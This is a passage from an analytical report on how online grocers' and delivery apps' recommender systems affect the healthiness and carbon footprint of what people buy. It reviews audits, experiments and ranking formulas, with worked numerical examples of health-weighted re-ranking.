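The most detailed comparison of individual online grocers is *The Online Grocery Marketing Scorecard* (Lin, Gardner and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, the consumer group that also criticised payments for placement. The researchers made three simulated shopping trips to each of 11 large American retailers between September 2023 and April 2024. They browsed privately, without logging in, and set the location with random postcodes. On each trip they visited the home page, five promotional pages, nine departments and the checkout, and searched for 15 common foods such as bread, bananas and frozen pizza. They recorded up to the first 15 marketed products on each page.

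Lin and colleagues adapted their definition of "healthy" from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition finalised in 2024. To count as healthy, an ordinary packaged food had to contain no more than 10% of the recommended daily limit for saturated fat, 15% for sodium and 10% for added sugar per serving. Its first ingredient also had to be something like fruit, whole grains or lean protein. A food was "unhealthy" if it reached 20% for any of the three nutrients, and "neutral" if it fell in between. Plain fruit and vegetables counted as healthy.

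The headline result, that 72% of marketed products were "not healthy", counts neutral products as well as unhealthy ones. About 40% to 44% were unhealthy, depending on the type of marketing, and nearly 30% were neutral.

The retailer scores instead count neutral products with healthy ones. Their combined share of marketed products makes up three quarters of each score, split equally between price offers, placement and other promotion. The last quarter is for usability, such as nutrition labels, search filters and access for disabled people. All figures in the table are percentages.

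| Retailer | Overall score | Price | Placement | Promotion | Usability | Placed products that were healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Foods | 72 | 80 | 73 | 69 | 66 | 38 |
| Safeway | 65 | 56 | 63 | 68 | 74 | 31 |
| Albertsons | 65 | 56 | 62 | 68 | 73 | 27 |
| Walmart | 63 | 59 | 58 | 60 | 76 | 24 |
| Target | 62 | 56 | 59 | 60 | 74 | 24 |
| Publix | 61 | 56 | 58 | 56 | 74 | 25 |
| Amazon Fresh | 61 | 58 | 62 | 56 | 67 | 30 |
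| Kroger | 59 | 54 | 58 | 54 | 70 | 30 |
| Costco | 56 | 60 | 55 | 37 | 72 | 29 |
| Fred Meyer | 56 | 41 | 57 | 55 | 70 | 32 |
| Sam's Club | 45 | 39 | 59 | 42 | 39 | 31 |

The placement columns matter most for judging a recommender because they cover recommendations, sponsored products and cross-promotions. Whole Foods has the highest official placement score, and the other retailers are nearly level, between 55 and 63. The ranking in the last column is quite different, although Whole Foods is still first. Fred Meyer rises from tenth to second, Sam's Club ties with Safeway, and Walmart and Target share last place.

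Some of the other scores are based on very little data. Lin and colleagues found only 28 products in Costco's promotion category, so one product could change that score by three or four points.

Lin and colleagues compared their results with an earlier American study by Moran and colleagues, which used NOVA and a nutrient model from the Pan American Health Organization. The earlier study classed 40% of placed products as healthy, compared with 29% in the study by Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues think different definitions partly explain the difference, so the two figures don't show that American websites got worse.

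Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what the shops had in stock, which is the main gap in their study. ATNi's figures for Walmart do little to fill this gap, because the two audits used different scores and covered different products. ATNi gave at least 3.5 stars to 39% of Walmart's own-brand products. Of the products that Walmart placed prominently on its website, 24% were healthy and 58% were healthy or neutral, so the website looks less healthy than the stock by the first figure and healthier by the second.

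### Promotions in Australia, South Africa and beyond

The Australian audit, from October 2023, recorded 12,152 promoted products, and 44% of those with a Health Star Rating had less than 3.5 stars. The figure was 46% at Coles and 43% at Woolworths. The more interesting result is the difference between types of placement:

| Type of placement | Share of products that were unhealthy |
|---|---|
| Advertisements and site content, such as banners | 53.7% |
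| Cross-promotions and recommendations | 43.5% |
| Top three rows of ordinary product lists | 38.9% |

The food in advertisements was the least healthy and the food in ordinary lists the healthiest, as one would expect if payment favours unhealthy food. But the comparison is imperfect, because not every banner is a paid advertisement, and the ordinary lists came partly from the auditors' own searches for items such as water, milk and chicken, a selection few advertisers would pick.

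In the South African study, fruit and vegetables were the largest category of promotions, at 23.4%, ahead of snacks and confectionery at 13.2%. Fresh produce doesn't need a warning label, so the 307 products with such bad results probably included little of it.

In South Africa, the promoted products can also be roughly compared with what shops stock. ATNi found that about 70% of 3,510 own-brand products would need a warning, against 89.9% of the promoted products. This suggests that the retailers promote the less healthy part of their range, although brands that pay for promotion may make less healthy food than the shops' own labels.

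ATNi's figures for other countries show no single pattern. In the United States, healthy products made up less than 20% of promotions in weekly flyers, while between 39% and 45% of own-brand products reached 3.5 stars. In France, healthy products took up less than 25% of catalogue space, but only 25% of own-brand products earned a Nutri-Score of A or B, so the promotions may be about as unhealthy as the stock. Flyers are also not recommenders, though the same manufacturers often pay for both.

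### Menus, labels and discounts in delivery apps

Most of what delivery apps sell is unhealthy before any ranking takes place. Morrison, Dono and colleagues (2026), in *Combo Deals, Junk Meals*, reviewed nine studies from four countries. All of them found that the apps featured unhealthy food more prominently than healthy food. Two of the studies scored every item on the menus they sampled, and *Combo Deals, Junk Meals* gives these results:

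| | 25,877 menu items | 13,841 menu items |
|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy items | 73% | 81% |
| Odds of having a picture, unhealthy against healthy | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Odds of being in a combination deal, unhealthy against healthy | 4.6 times | 6.5 times |

The smaller sample came from independent takeaways on Uber Eats in Sydney. Combination deals included about 8% of its items overall, but nearly 10% of the unhealthy ones and under 2% of the healthy ones. Part of this difference is almost inevitable, because a typical deal, such as a burger with chips and a cola, is an unhealthy meal. *Digital marketing techniques within online food retail platforms* also reports that unhealthy items on these menus were more likely to appear under "Most Popular". That label probably reflects past orders, and it encourages more orders of the same items.

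"Healthy" labels are not much help. Bennett, Zorbas and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy or misleading?*, checked restaurants that a leading delivery platform in the Australian state of Victoria had labelled healthy. In conference results on Uber Eats' "healthy" category, only 106 outlets (7.5%) were classed as healthy, and the category included 104 petrol-station convenience stores. A ranking that used such a label to boost healthy restaurants would mostly boost ordinary takeaways.

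An older audit by the health agency VicHealth is one of the few that measured how far down the listings healthy outlets appear. It compared rich and poor suburbs on Deliveroo, Menulog and Uber Eats during the pandemic. According to the trade publication B&T, people in low-income suburbs had to scroll past 23 unhealthy outlets to reach a healthy one, up from 12 before the pandemic. In high-income suburbs they scrolled past 7. This measure suits a campaign because anyone can understand it, but it depends so heavily on a single outlet that the number can double if one salad bar closes.

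Discounts are common too. Huang, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Menu item prices and promotions offered on a meal delivery app*, analysed more than 21 million menu items from 71,532 outlets on Just Eat in Britain. About two thirds of the outlets had at least one promotion, and those delivering to more deprived areas tended to have more. In Scotland, Food Standards Scotland found that people saw an average of seven promotions per order from chains and five from independent outlets between the home page and the checkout.

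News reports in October 2026 said that discounts in Australian delivery apps steer people towards fast food. *Discounts in delivery apps lead to fast food more often than to a healthy choice* (Grinko, 2026), a Russian-language report, says that the researchers held 12 focus groups with 112 adults. They did not audit the apps. Many participants looked for discounts before deciding what to eat, and said that a good offer eased their guilt about unhealthy food. Most said they would ignore calorie information when ordering a treat.

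The primary paper is most likely *Deals for delivery*, by Morrison, Pettigrew and colleagues, in the *Australian and New Zealand Journal of Public Health*. Adelaide University's page *Miss Jessica Morrison* lists it among her 2026 publications, and the reports cover the same subject and quote Morrison as the lead researcher. Focus groups can help explain why people click on offers, but they can't show how much more fast food people order as a result.

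### Cyber food swamps

A food swamp is an area where unhealthy outlets crowd out the rest. Zhang and colleagues asked whether delivery apps create the same thing online. They divided Beijing into 4,921 small areas and calculated what share of the restaurants delivering to each area sell fast food. They then used 3.86 million orders placed by 91,879 regular users in 2017 and 2018 to estimate how the chance of a fast-food order depended on that share and on the user's fast-food habit over the previous six months.

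When the local share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of ordering fast food were 22% higher. The paper's abstract describes this as a 22% rise in probability, which overstates it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Fast food made up about 28% of orders, so the odds were 0.28 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.39. Raising them by 22% gives 0.47, which is a probability of about 32%. That is about four more fast food orders in every hundred, which is still a meaningful effect across a large city.

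This link may not be causal, since people who like fast food may live or work near a lot of it. Zhang and colleagues looked at 1,892 users whose usual ordering place had changed, by nearly 12 km on average. They called a place "high" if more than 20% of the restaurants available there sold fast food. They used people who had moved between two places of the same type to estimate what would have happened without a change in type.

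| Type of move | Users, 2018 | Change in share of fast-food orders, 2018 | Change in 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 208 | +1.6% | +0.2% |
| High to low | 246 | −7.6% | −9.6% |

Moving away from fast food seems to have helped, while moving towards it had very little effect. Zhang and colleagues see this as good news for healthier recommendations. I think it is also a reason for some caution about the causal claim, because a simple effect of availability should work in both directions. The groups are small, and the published uncertainty bands are 50% intervals, which are far narrower than the usual 95%. People also often change jobs or start living with someone when they move, which can change what they eat.

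Several of the findings also count against the idea that apps make diets worse. The online selection was slightly healthier than the one within a kilometre, since fast food made up 21.2% of restaurants online and 22.1% nearby. Habit also mattered more than surroundings. A fast-food habit that was ten percentage points stronger was associated with 38% higher odds, while a ten-point increase in the local share of fast food raised the odds by only 7.7% for users over 40. People in larger cities relied more on fast food in 2018, but that difference had disappeared by 2024. However, the app gave people access to about three times as many restaurants, and the areas with the most fast food covered a larger area online than offline.

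The study treats any order from a fast-food outlet as unhealthy, whatever the customer picked. More importantly, it measures which restaurants were available, not how the app ranked them. Two apps with the same restaurants would get the same score even if one listed salads first and the other listed fried chicken first.

### Is it the algorithm?

A page of recommendations can be unhealthy for at least four reasons. The shop may stock mostly unhealthy food, customers may prefer it, brands may pay to promote it, or the algorithm may rank it higher than customers' tastes would justify. Each cause calls for a different remedy. For example, a new ranking formula will do little for a delivery app in a town where almost all the restaurants sell unhealthy food.

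The catalogue a system draws from clearly explains much of how healthy its recommendations are. About 65% to 70% of packaged foods on Australian supermarket shelves are ultra-processed, according to *Milking it* (Baker, 2026). A system that picked packaged products at random would recommend mostly ultra-processed food. The menus in *Combo Deals, Junk Meals* leave even less room for a healthy ranking.

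The best-known attempt to isolate the algorithm's effect dates from 2017, when Trattner and Elsweiler ran nine recommendation algorithms on recipes and user activity from Allrecipes. The recipes were fairly unhealthy overall, and users interacted most with the least healthy ones. The algorithms tended to favour popular recipes, so on average they promoted unhealthy food. No company had paid for placement in these tests, which shows that ordinary prediction can produce an unhealthy list even without advertising. But recipes are free and people may save them without cooking them, so the size of the effect would probably be different in a supermarket.

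Newer work has also tested price offers. *Out of home food selection behaviour* describes a randomised trial in which people ordered an imaginary meal from a British pizza chain's menu that showed all, some or none of the usual offers. According to the summary in *Fast Food Online Delivery Purchase Behaviour*, people chose 7% to 8% fewer calories without the offers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data were slightly more likely if the offers had no effect than if they had one. Nobody paid for the pizza, so a discount may have mattered less than it would in real life.

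Habits seem important in the Chinese data, but their effect is hard to separate from the algorithm's in any record of past orders. Someone who ordered fried chicken ten times may love it, or may have seen it at the top of the page each time. Fast-food outlets made up about 19% of the platform's restaurants but received 28% of the orders, a difference that taste, price, speed or ranking could each explain.

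An audit with access to the company's systems could separate the causes reasonably well. It would need orders from a small share of shuffled pages, which are free of position bias. The auditor would then build several versions of the same page for the same customers and calculate the exposure-weighted score of each. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Version of the page | Health stars | What the change from the row above measures |
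|---|---|---|
| Everything the customer could buy, in random order | 2.9 | – |
| Ranked by a model that learns only from shuffled pages | 2.7 | Customers' tastes |
| Ranked by the current model, without paid placements | 2.5 | What the current algorithm adds |
| The page as customers see it | 2.3 | Paid placement |

In this example, the page falls 1.2 stars short of the 3.5-star threshold. The catalogue accounts for 0.6 stars of the shortfall, and customers' tastes, the algorithm and paid placement account for 0.2 stars each. The company could improve the page by changing the algorithm or selling fewer places to snack brands, but to average 3.5 stars it would have to actively favour healthy products or change what it stocks.

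The split is only approximate. Even when the page is shuffled, shoppers' tastes reflect years of earlier advertising, and manufacturers' payments can influence what a shop stocks as well as what it shows. The table also covers only what people see. Finding out what they would buy would require an A/B test.

Outsiders can do part of this measurement by opening several accounts at the same address, buying mostly vegetables with some and mostly snacks with others for a couple of months, and then comparing the pages on the same evening. If two accounts with the same purchase history get nearly the same page, then differences between the vegetable and snack accounts come mainly from purchase history. The method can't reveal who paid for which placements, because a cooperative marketing agreement may leave no label on the page.

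## Measuring the environmental cost of what is recommended and sold

A nutrient score describes the food in one basket, however many baskets the shop sells, whereas emissions add up across all of them. A recommender can therefore change a shop's environmental impact by changing which products people buy or how many they buy. Most published measures cover only the choice of products.

Suppose an online shop introduces a ranking that favours products with lower emissions. The new ranking also matches people's preferences better, so sales go up.

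| | Old ranking | New ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items sold per week | 1,000 | 1,120 | +12% |
| Emissions per item | 10 kg | 9 kg | −10% |
| Total emissions | 10,000 kg | 10,080 kg | +0.8% |

The shop could truthfully say that average emissions per product had fallen by 10%, even though its total emissions had risen by about 1%. Total emissions rise whenever the number of products sold grows by more than 11.1%, because 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.111.

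Add-ons distort the average even more. If a customer buys a phone that caused 60 kg of emissions, the average per item is 60 kg. If the site's recommendations then lead the customer to add a 3 kg charger and a 1 kg case, the average falls to about 21 kg while the total rises to 64 kg. A per-item score would show a large improvement.

### Where a carbon footprint comes from

A product's carbon footprint is the greenhouse gas emissions attributed to it, measured in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Analysts calculate it through life-cycle assessment, in which they list the stages of the product's life, estimate the materials and energy used at each, and add up the emissions. Some footprints cover only emissions up to when the product leaves the factory, while others include transport, use and disposal, so figures for similar products may not be comparable.

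Suppose making a 200 g T-shirt emits 4 kg of CO2e. Sending it from China to Europe adds about 0.05 kg by ship or 1.4 kg by air, a difference that a factory-gate footprint would not include. How often people wear the shirt matters even more, and no shop knows this about its customers. Excluding washing, the shipped shirt comes to 0.14 kg per wear if its owner wears it 30 times, and the flown one to 1.1 kg per wear if its owner wears it five times.

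Emissions also vary widely between products of the same kind. In a 2018 study of farms around the world, Poore and Nemecek found that beef from beef herds emits about 20 kg of CO2 equivalent per 100 g of protein at the 10th percentile of producers and 105 kg at the 90th. A shop that uses the average figure for all its beef can compare beef with beans fairly well, but it can't compare one beef product with another. A carbon footprint also leaves out water use, pollution from dyes and damage to wildlife.

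### Filling in the missing numbers

Most products have no published footprint. Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026), in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, had assessments for 866 products and wanted to estimate footprints for 72,000 products on Amazon. For each Amazon product, they found the five assessed products with the most similar descriptions and gave these to a language model as examples.

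The researchers tested the method by hiding known footprints, and compared it with two simpler methods. The rank correlation in the table measures how well each method orders products by footprint, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Median error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five similar products | 123 kg | 0.73 |
| Language model without examples | 93 kg | 0.06 |
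| Language model with five examples | 59 kg | 0.52 |

An error of 59 kg is larger than the whole footprint of many household products. The best method also depends on whether the estimates are used to rank products or to calculate a total. The order matters most for ranking, and the simple average comes closest to getting it right, but an accurate total requires accurate amounts. Vestrum and colleagues used a small language model, so a current one would probably do better, but no model can determine from a product's title whether the factory ran on coal.

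Errors like these can exaggerate the savings a shop reports when it ranks products by estimated footprint. Suppose ten kettles each have a true footprint of 30 kg, but the estimates range from 10 to 50. Ranking them from lowest to highest will put the kettle estimated at 10 kg first, and the shop will report a cut of two thirds even though the true footprint is the same. An auditor should therefore check the products that the new ranking promotes, rather than a random sample of the catalogue, against better data.

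In tests on past Amazon reviews, Vestrum and colleagues cut the average estimated footprint of recommended electronics by up to 86% while losing at most 5% of ranking accuracy. Part of that cut probably comes from recommending different kinds of product, such as a cable in place of a monitor, but someone who needs a monitor will still buy one. Nobody bought anything in these tests, so they can't show how sales would change.

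Food is somewhat easier, because a recipe's footprint is roughly the sum of its ingredients' footprints. Kalisvaart, Mansoury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Carbon Footprint-Aware Recommender Systems for Greener Item Recommendation*, calculated footprints for about 5,600 recipes this way. They still had to work out ingredient quantities, including vague ones such as "a pinch", and they found no standard source for the ingredients' footprints. Most recipes had a small footprint, but a few with large amounts of meat had a very high one. Users' ratings showed no clear link to emissions, so a system that learns from ratings is unlikely to favour greener recipes. The nine standard algorithms they tested did not take emissions into account.

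### Sustainability measures for recommenders

Felfernig, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems*, collect formulas that a company could add to its usual reports. The most relevant for a shop are:

- **Average footprint:** the mean footprint of the items recommended to each user, averaged over all users.
- **Green share:** the number of recommended items with a green label, such as the EU Ecolabel, divided by the number of all recommended items.
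- **Label coverage:** the share of the catalogue for which the shop knows whether a product is green.
- **Reuse:** the rate at which people reuse items with the recommender, minus the rate without it.

The first two measures cover what the shop shows but not how much it sells. Label coverage matters because a shop can raise its green share by labelling more products without changing its recommendations. Kalisvaart and colleagues improve on the plain average by giving more weight to products near the top of the list, as the exposure-weighted health score does.

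Felfernig and colleagues also give a formula for energy savings, which compares, for example, a household's yearly energy use with and without a recommender. The same approach would work for shopping:

change in emissions = emissions from everything a customer buys with the new ranking − emissions from everything the customer would have bought with the old one.

This is the right quantity, but it is much harder to measure than an average footprint. Felfernig and colleagues say that the field has no agreed benchmark or set of measures, so for now a reviewer has to compare companies' claims one by one.

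### Whether recommendations make people buy more

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Advancing Sustainability via Recommender Systems* that systems built to maximise engagement may encourage overconsumption. They also suggest that better matches between products and buyers could reduce waste from unwanted purchases. Both effects are plausible, but the survey doesn't measure either.

The most useful evidence on total spending comes from an experiment at Alibaba. For part of one day in the summer of 2019, the company turned off personalisation on its home page for a random half of 555,800 customers and showed them generally popular products instead. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect on purchases from the home page and from the search bar. The totals here are the sums of the two.

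| Per customer | With personalisation | Change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from the home page | 0.022 | −0.019 |
| Orders from search | 0.106 | +0.0075 |
| Total orders | 0.128 | −0.0115 (−9%) |
| Sales from the home page | 1.36 | −1.11 |
| Sales from search | 9.11 | +0.58 |
| Total sales | 10.47 | −0.52 (−5%) |

Removing personalisation cut home-page sales by 81%, but customers who didn't find what they wanted there searched for it, and the extra search sales made up 53% of the loss. Home-page sales alone therefore overstate the effect of personalisation on total sales. That effect is uncertain, with a 95% range from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 1% if the errors in the two sales figures are independent. The fall in orders is much clearer, at roughly 7% to 11%.

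Personalisation probably made people buy more on Alibaba that day. Some of them might otherwise have bought the same things a day later or from another shop, and Yuan and colleagues warn against applying the results to longer periods. The trial compared personalised recommendations with popular products, so it doesn't show what would happen with no recommendations.

One result suggests that recommendations can create demand as well as meet it. When the home page did not use personal data, it showed about four times as many products in two categories, furniture and a "grocery" category that included bin bags and cushions. Customers then viewed 26% more of these products through search. They also used more general search terms, which suggests that they had become interested in a type of product rather than a particular one.

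In a two-year experiment at Wayfair, Korganbekova and Zuber found that, for dining chairs, personalised rankings raised purchases by 2.4% and revenue by 2.1% compared with a list of bestsellers. Because the experiment ran for so long, a delay of a day or a week can't explain its results.

The lower return rate for personalised products only partly offsets the increase in purchases. The model implies that customers returned about 6% of purchases. If the 10% reduction in the return rate applied to every purchase, 1,000 purchases with 61 returns would become 1,024 purchases with 57 returns. Customers would return four fewer purchases and keep 28 more.

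A smaller field experiment supports the same conclusion. *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) estimates that recommendations created benefits worth 3.8% of a retailer's sales. The retailer received two thirds of this, or about 2.5% of sales, as additional revenue, and customers got the rest through lower prices. The recommendations also partly replaced searching and browsing by category.

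Showing more recommendations doesn't always increase sales. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study of 1.6 million Alibaba customers in which showing more products raised the chance of a purchase at first and then lowered it. In another study, recommendations raised both views and sales on phones but only views on computers.

Recommendations also move sales between sellers. At Wayfair, smaller sellers' revenue rose by 20% with personalised rankings. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, which analyses the same Alibaba trial, found that turning off personalisation hurt niche merchants most. But *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, a randomised experiment with 1,138,238 users of a North American retailer, found that "customers also bought" recommendations made sales less diverse. These results are compatible because the first two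 trials compare personalisation with showing everyone popular products, which concentrates sales heavily, while the third compares recommendations with none. Moving a sale from one chair to a similar chair has little effect on emissions unless one lasts longer or is shipped a shorter distance.

The evidence suggests that good recommendations raise a platform's own sales by a few per cent. None of these studies shows how much recommendations raise people's total consumption.

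### Purchases that the platform can't see

A platform's A/B test records only what customers buy on that platform. If a customer buys a lamp there instead of at a local shop, the test counts an extra sale, even though the total number of lamps sold is unchanged.

This matters in the example at the start, where the shop sold 120 more items and emissions rose by 80 kg. If eight of those items replaced purchases elsewhere that would have emitted 10 kg each, total emissions didn't change. If 60 did, total emissions fell by 520 kg. The platform can't tell from its own data which of these happened.

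A reviewer could ask a random sample from each test group to share receipts or card statements for a few months, or match the groups to a panel of households that already record all their shopping. The sample would have to be large, because household spending varies so much that differences of a few per cent are hard to detect. Until someone does this, a company shouldn't claim that its ranking cuts emissions, and its critics shouldn't count every extra sale as extra consumption.

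### Shein and Temu

The environmental cost of fashion recommendations is hard to measure because they influence what factories make as well as what people buy. Shein, a clothing retailer founded in China, says its suppliers first make a new design in batches of 100 to 200. The app shows it to shoppers, and Shein orders more if it sells. An ordinary A/B test misses part of this effect because both groups choose from a catalogue that everyone's earlier clicks helped create.

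Temu, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company PDD, also opens on a personalised feed. It has offered coupons through a spinning wheel, and games in which people earn free products by returning each day or inviting friends. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, complained to the European Commission in June 2025 about similar features at Shein. BEUC gave examples including countdown timers, endless scrolling, a game called Puppy Keep and a phone that received 12 notifications from the app in one day. Shein replied that it was working constructively with the authorities to show its commitment to EU law.

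Features like these mostly aim to bring people back to the app more often and keep them there longer. If they work, they increase the number of items sold, which a footprint per item doesn't measure. However, BEUC's evidence shows only how the app is designed, and neither company appears to have published an experiment on how many extra clothes people buy because of that design. People would probably buy a lot at such low prices even from a plain list.

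Shein's main reply to its environmental critics is that small batches prevent waste and leave only a low single-digit percentage of its stock unsold. Less unsold stock does mean fewer garments made per sale, but total production also depends on how many garments people buy. Suppose a traditional retailer fails to sell 30% of what it makes and Shein fails to sell 3%. The traditional retailer makes 1.43 garments for each one it sells, and Shein makes 1.03. If Shein's method also leads people to buy 39% more clothes, factories make as many as before.

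Shein reported emissions of about 9 million tonnes in 2022 and nearly 17 million in 2023, when transport accounted for more than a third. Shein sold much more in 2023, so the increase is weak evidence about the feed in particular, but it shows that emissions can grow fast even when little stock goes unsold. Temu attributes its low prices to connecting shoppers directly with manufacturers, which may also reduce unsold stock but doesn't limit how much people buy.

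Returns add to the waste. The European Environment Agency estimated in 2024 that Europeans return about a fifth of the clothes they buy online and that roughly a third of those returns are destroyed. That is about seven in every hundred garments sold online. These figures cover online clothing sales in general, not Shein or Temu specifically. A seller may refund a cheap item and tell the customer to keep it, so a low return rate doesn't always mean less waste. An auditor should therefore count refunds as well as returned parcels.

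EU action against Temu covers some of these features. When the European Commission opened proceedings in October 2024, its concerns included game-like reward programmes that might be addictive. The €200 million fine Temu later received was over illegal products, and it has since promised to examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

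### Food that nobody eats

Households, restaurants and shops wasted about 1.05 billion tonnes of food in 2022, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Food Waste Index Report 2024*. Households accounted for 60% of this and shops for 12%, so a grocer that measures only the food it throws away itself misses most of the waste.

Recommendations could increase household food waste. If a checkout prompt leads someone to buy a second bag of salad and they throw away half of the salad, the emissions per portion eaten double. Saved lists can have the same effect when people reorder food they haven't finished. But a good reminder can prevent a duplicate purchase, and better predictions of demand help a shop order the right amount.

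Promoting food that is close to its use-by date is harder to judge. The recommendation prevents waste if customers eat the food, but if they throw it away at home, the waste won't appear in the shop's records and the shop will report a success. A reviewer can check by asking a sample of customers a week later what they threw away, or by paying some of them to weigh it.

### Where health and climate aims conflict

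In a 2022 study, Clark and colleagues estimated the environmental impact of 57,000 food and drink products sold in Britain and Ireland and found that the more nutritious ones generally did less damage. Sugary drinks were an exception. A ranking by carbon alone could therefore put cola and sweets near the top, because sugar is easy to grow and they have a low footprint.

The table describes typical products, and individual brands can differ.

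| Replacement | Health | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Bean chilli for a beef burger | Usually better | Much lower |
| Plant-based mince for beef mince | Often less saturated fat, but can be salty and is usually ultra-processed | Much lower |
| Oat drink for cow's milk | Less protein, and less calcium and iodine unless the maker adds them | Lower |
| Skimmed milk for whole milk | Less saturated fat | Hardly any change overall |
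| Farmed prawns for chicken | Similar | Often higher |
| Cola for orange juice | Worse | Often lower |

Whether a meat substitute ranks as healthier than meat can depend on the health measure. Plant-based mince scores worse than beef on processing but often better on nutrients. The climate case for the substitute is strong either way, so a shop that rejects it for being ultra-processed should at least offer beans or lentils instead.

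If a shop moves customers from whole to skimmed milk, its reported emissions may fall even though the number of cows stays the same. Both milks come from the same cows, and the dairy sells the cream it skims off as butter or ice cream. Analysts often divide a cow's emissions between these products according to their fat and protein, which gives skimmed milk a lower footprint per litre than whole milk. The public-health benefit of the switch is also smaller than it looks if the same customers, or others, eat the cream.

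Buying oat milk instead of cow's milk reduces demand for dairy cows. Poore and Nemecek estimate average greenhouse gas emissions at about 3.2 kg of CO2 equivalent per litre for cow's milk and 0.9 kg for oat milk. For someone who relies on milk for calcium, the shop should recommend oat milk fortified with calcium.

Fresh fruit and vegetables spoil faster than crisps, and the resulting waste can put health and climate goals in conflict. If a healthier ranking sells more spinach but people throw a third of it away, the health and climate benefits are smaller than they appear from the sales figures. A combined score would hide all these cases, so the reviewer should report health and emissions separately and look closely at any product that does well on one and badly on the other.

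## Putting health and sustainability into the ranking

A shop that has a health score and a carbon footprint for each product can use them in its ranking by several methods. The table lists these methods from the smallest change to the system to the largest.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and filters | The information beside a product, or the selection for people who ask | A score for each product |
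| Re-ranking | The order of a finished list | A score for each product on the list |
| Weighted score | The formula that sorts the candidates | Scores and predictions on comparable scales |
| Hard constraint | Which pages the system may show | A minimum that the shop's stock can meet |
| Health information in training | What the model learns | Scores for most of the catalogue, and retraining |
| Long-term reward | What the model counts as success | Months of data on the same customers |

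An auditor can check the first four fairly easily, because the rule is in a label, a formula or a setting. In the last two, the health information becomes part of a model with a very large number of learned values, so an auditor can only find out what effect it has by testing the model.

### Labels and filters

A label doesn't change the order of products, so it costs the shop little and overrides nobody's choice, but people can ignore it. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose from four instant coffees or four hotels that matched their stated preferences about equally well. A language model wrote a reason for each recommendation. Reasons that simply named a sustainability feature, such as recyclable packaging, left choices essentially unchanged. People picked a sustainable option 69%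 of the time when the text described the feature's benefit, and 67% when it mentioned what other buyers do.

The participants saw no prices or real brands, which would compete with the message in a shop. Recyclable packaging is also a poor guide to the emissions from growing the coffee. A shop that tells customers what other buyers do needs sales figures to support the claim.

Filters are stronger, but they only affect people who switch them on, and they depend on complete data. The Dutch supermarket that Jansen and Bennin studied had a Nutri-Score for only 22% of its products. A filter for grade A would hide every product without a grade, probably including fresh produce such as loose carrots.

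A filter is essential for allergies, because a model that predicts tastes will recommend a dish with a small chance of containing peanuts if the user is likely enough to buy it. Trattner and Elsweiler (2017), in *Food Recommender Systems Important Contributions, Challenges and Future Research Directions*, point out that standard recommendation methods work poorly for people with allergies or strict diets.

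### Re-ranking a finished list

Re-ranking works with any recommender, requires no retraining, and is easy to switch off if it goes wrong. Kalisvaart and colleagues did it for recipes with the formula

score = α × predicted rating + (1 − α) × greenness,

where greenness is a recipe's carbon footprint converted to a scale from 0 to 5, with 5 the greenest. With α at 1 only the rating counts, and with α at 0 only greenness does. For all the algorithms they tried, a small loss of accuracy bought a much larger gain in greenness.

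The loss may be larger than it looks. In the test data, 77% of the ratings were five stars, so almost any order looked accurate. For lists of ten, random predictions scored 0.86 out of 1 and the best algorithm scored 0.97. A drop of 0.05 would therefore remove nearly half of the best algorithm's gain over random predictions.

Re-ranking can only reorder the items that earlier steps selected. If the first model keeps 20 snacks for a customer and 18 of them are crisps, the re-ranker can move the other two to the top, but the rest of the list will still be crisps. A reviewer should check how healthy the candidates are before blaming the re-ranking formula.

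### A weighted score, worked through

The same kind of formula can sort all the candidates instead of a finished list. In the earlier example of crisps, apples and nuts, relevance is each product's chance of purchase divided by that of the crisps. The health scores are illustrative, and 1 is the healthiest.

| Product | Relevance | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Crisps | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Apples | 0.8 | 0.9 |
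| Nuts | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The shop ranks by

score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × health,

where λ is the weight on health, between 0 and 1. The crisps score 1 − 0.8λ and the apples 0.8 + 0.1λ. The two are equal when 0.9λ = 0.2, so apples overtake crisps once λ exceeds about 0.22. Nuts overtake crisps at about 0.44.

With viewing weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three places, 1,000 visitors would produce these results:

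| λ | Order | Exposure-weighted health | Purchases | Revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | Crisps, apples, nuts | 0.51 | 172 | $368 | $94 |
| 0.22 to 0.44 | Apples, crisps, nuts | 0.65 | 164 | $336 | $79 |
| Above 0.44 | Apples, nuts, crisps | 0.70 | 156 | $344 | $77 |

At λ = 0.3, exposure-weighted health rises from 0.51 to 0.65, while purchases fall by about 5%, revenue by about 9% and margin by about 15%. How large the loss looks therefore depends on which figure the company uses. A company that uses revenue should prefer λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.3, because the higher weight moves the expensive nuts up the ranking, which improves health further and loses less revenue.

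The result also changes in steps. An A/B test comparing λ = 0.25 with λ = 0.40 would show no difference in this row, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the weight hardly matters.

The effect of a weight also depends on the scales of the scores. If the shop used the raw chances of purchase (0.10, 0.08 and 0.06) in the formula instead of relevance, apples would overtake crisps at a λ of about 0.03. If it kept relevance but narrowed the range of health scores so that crisps got 0.45 and apples 0.55, apples would not overtake crisps until λ reached 0.67. With scores like these, a company could announce a 30% weight on health without changing the ranking.

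### A weighted score at lunch

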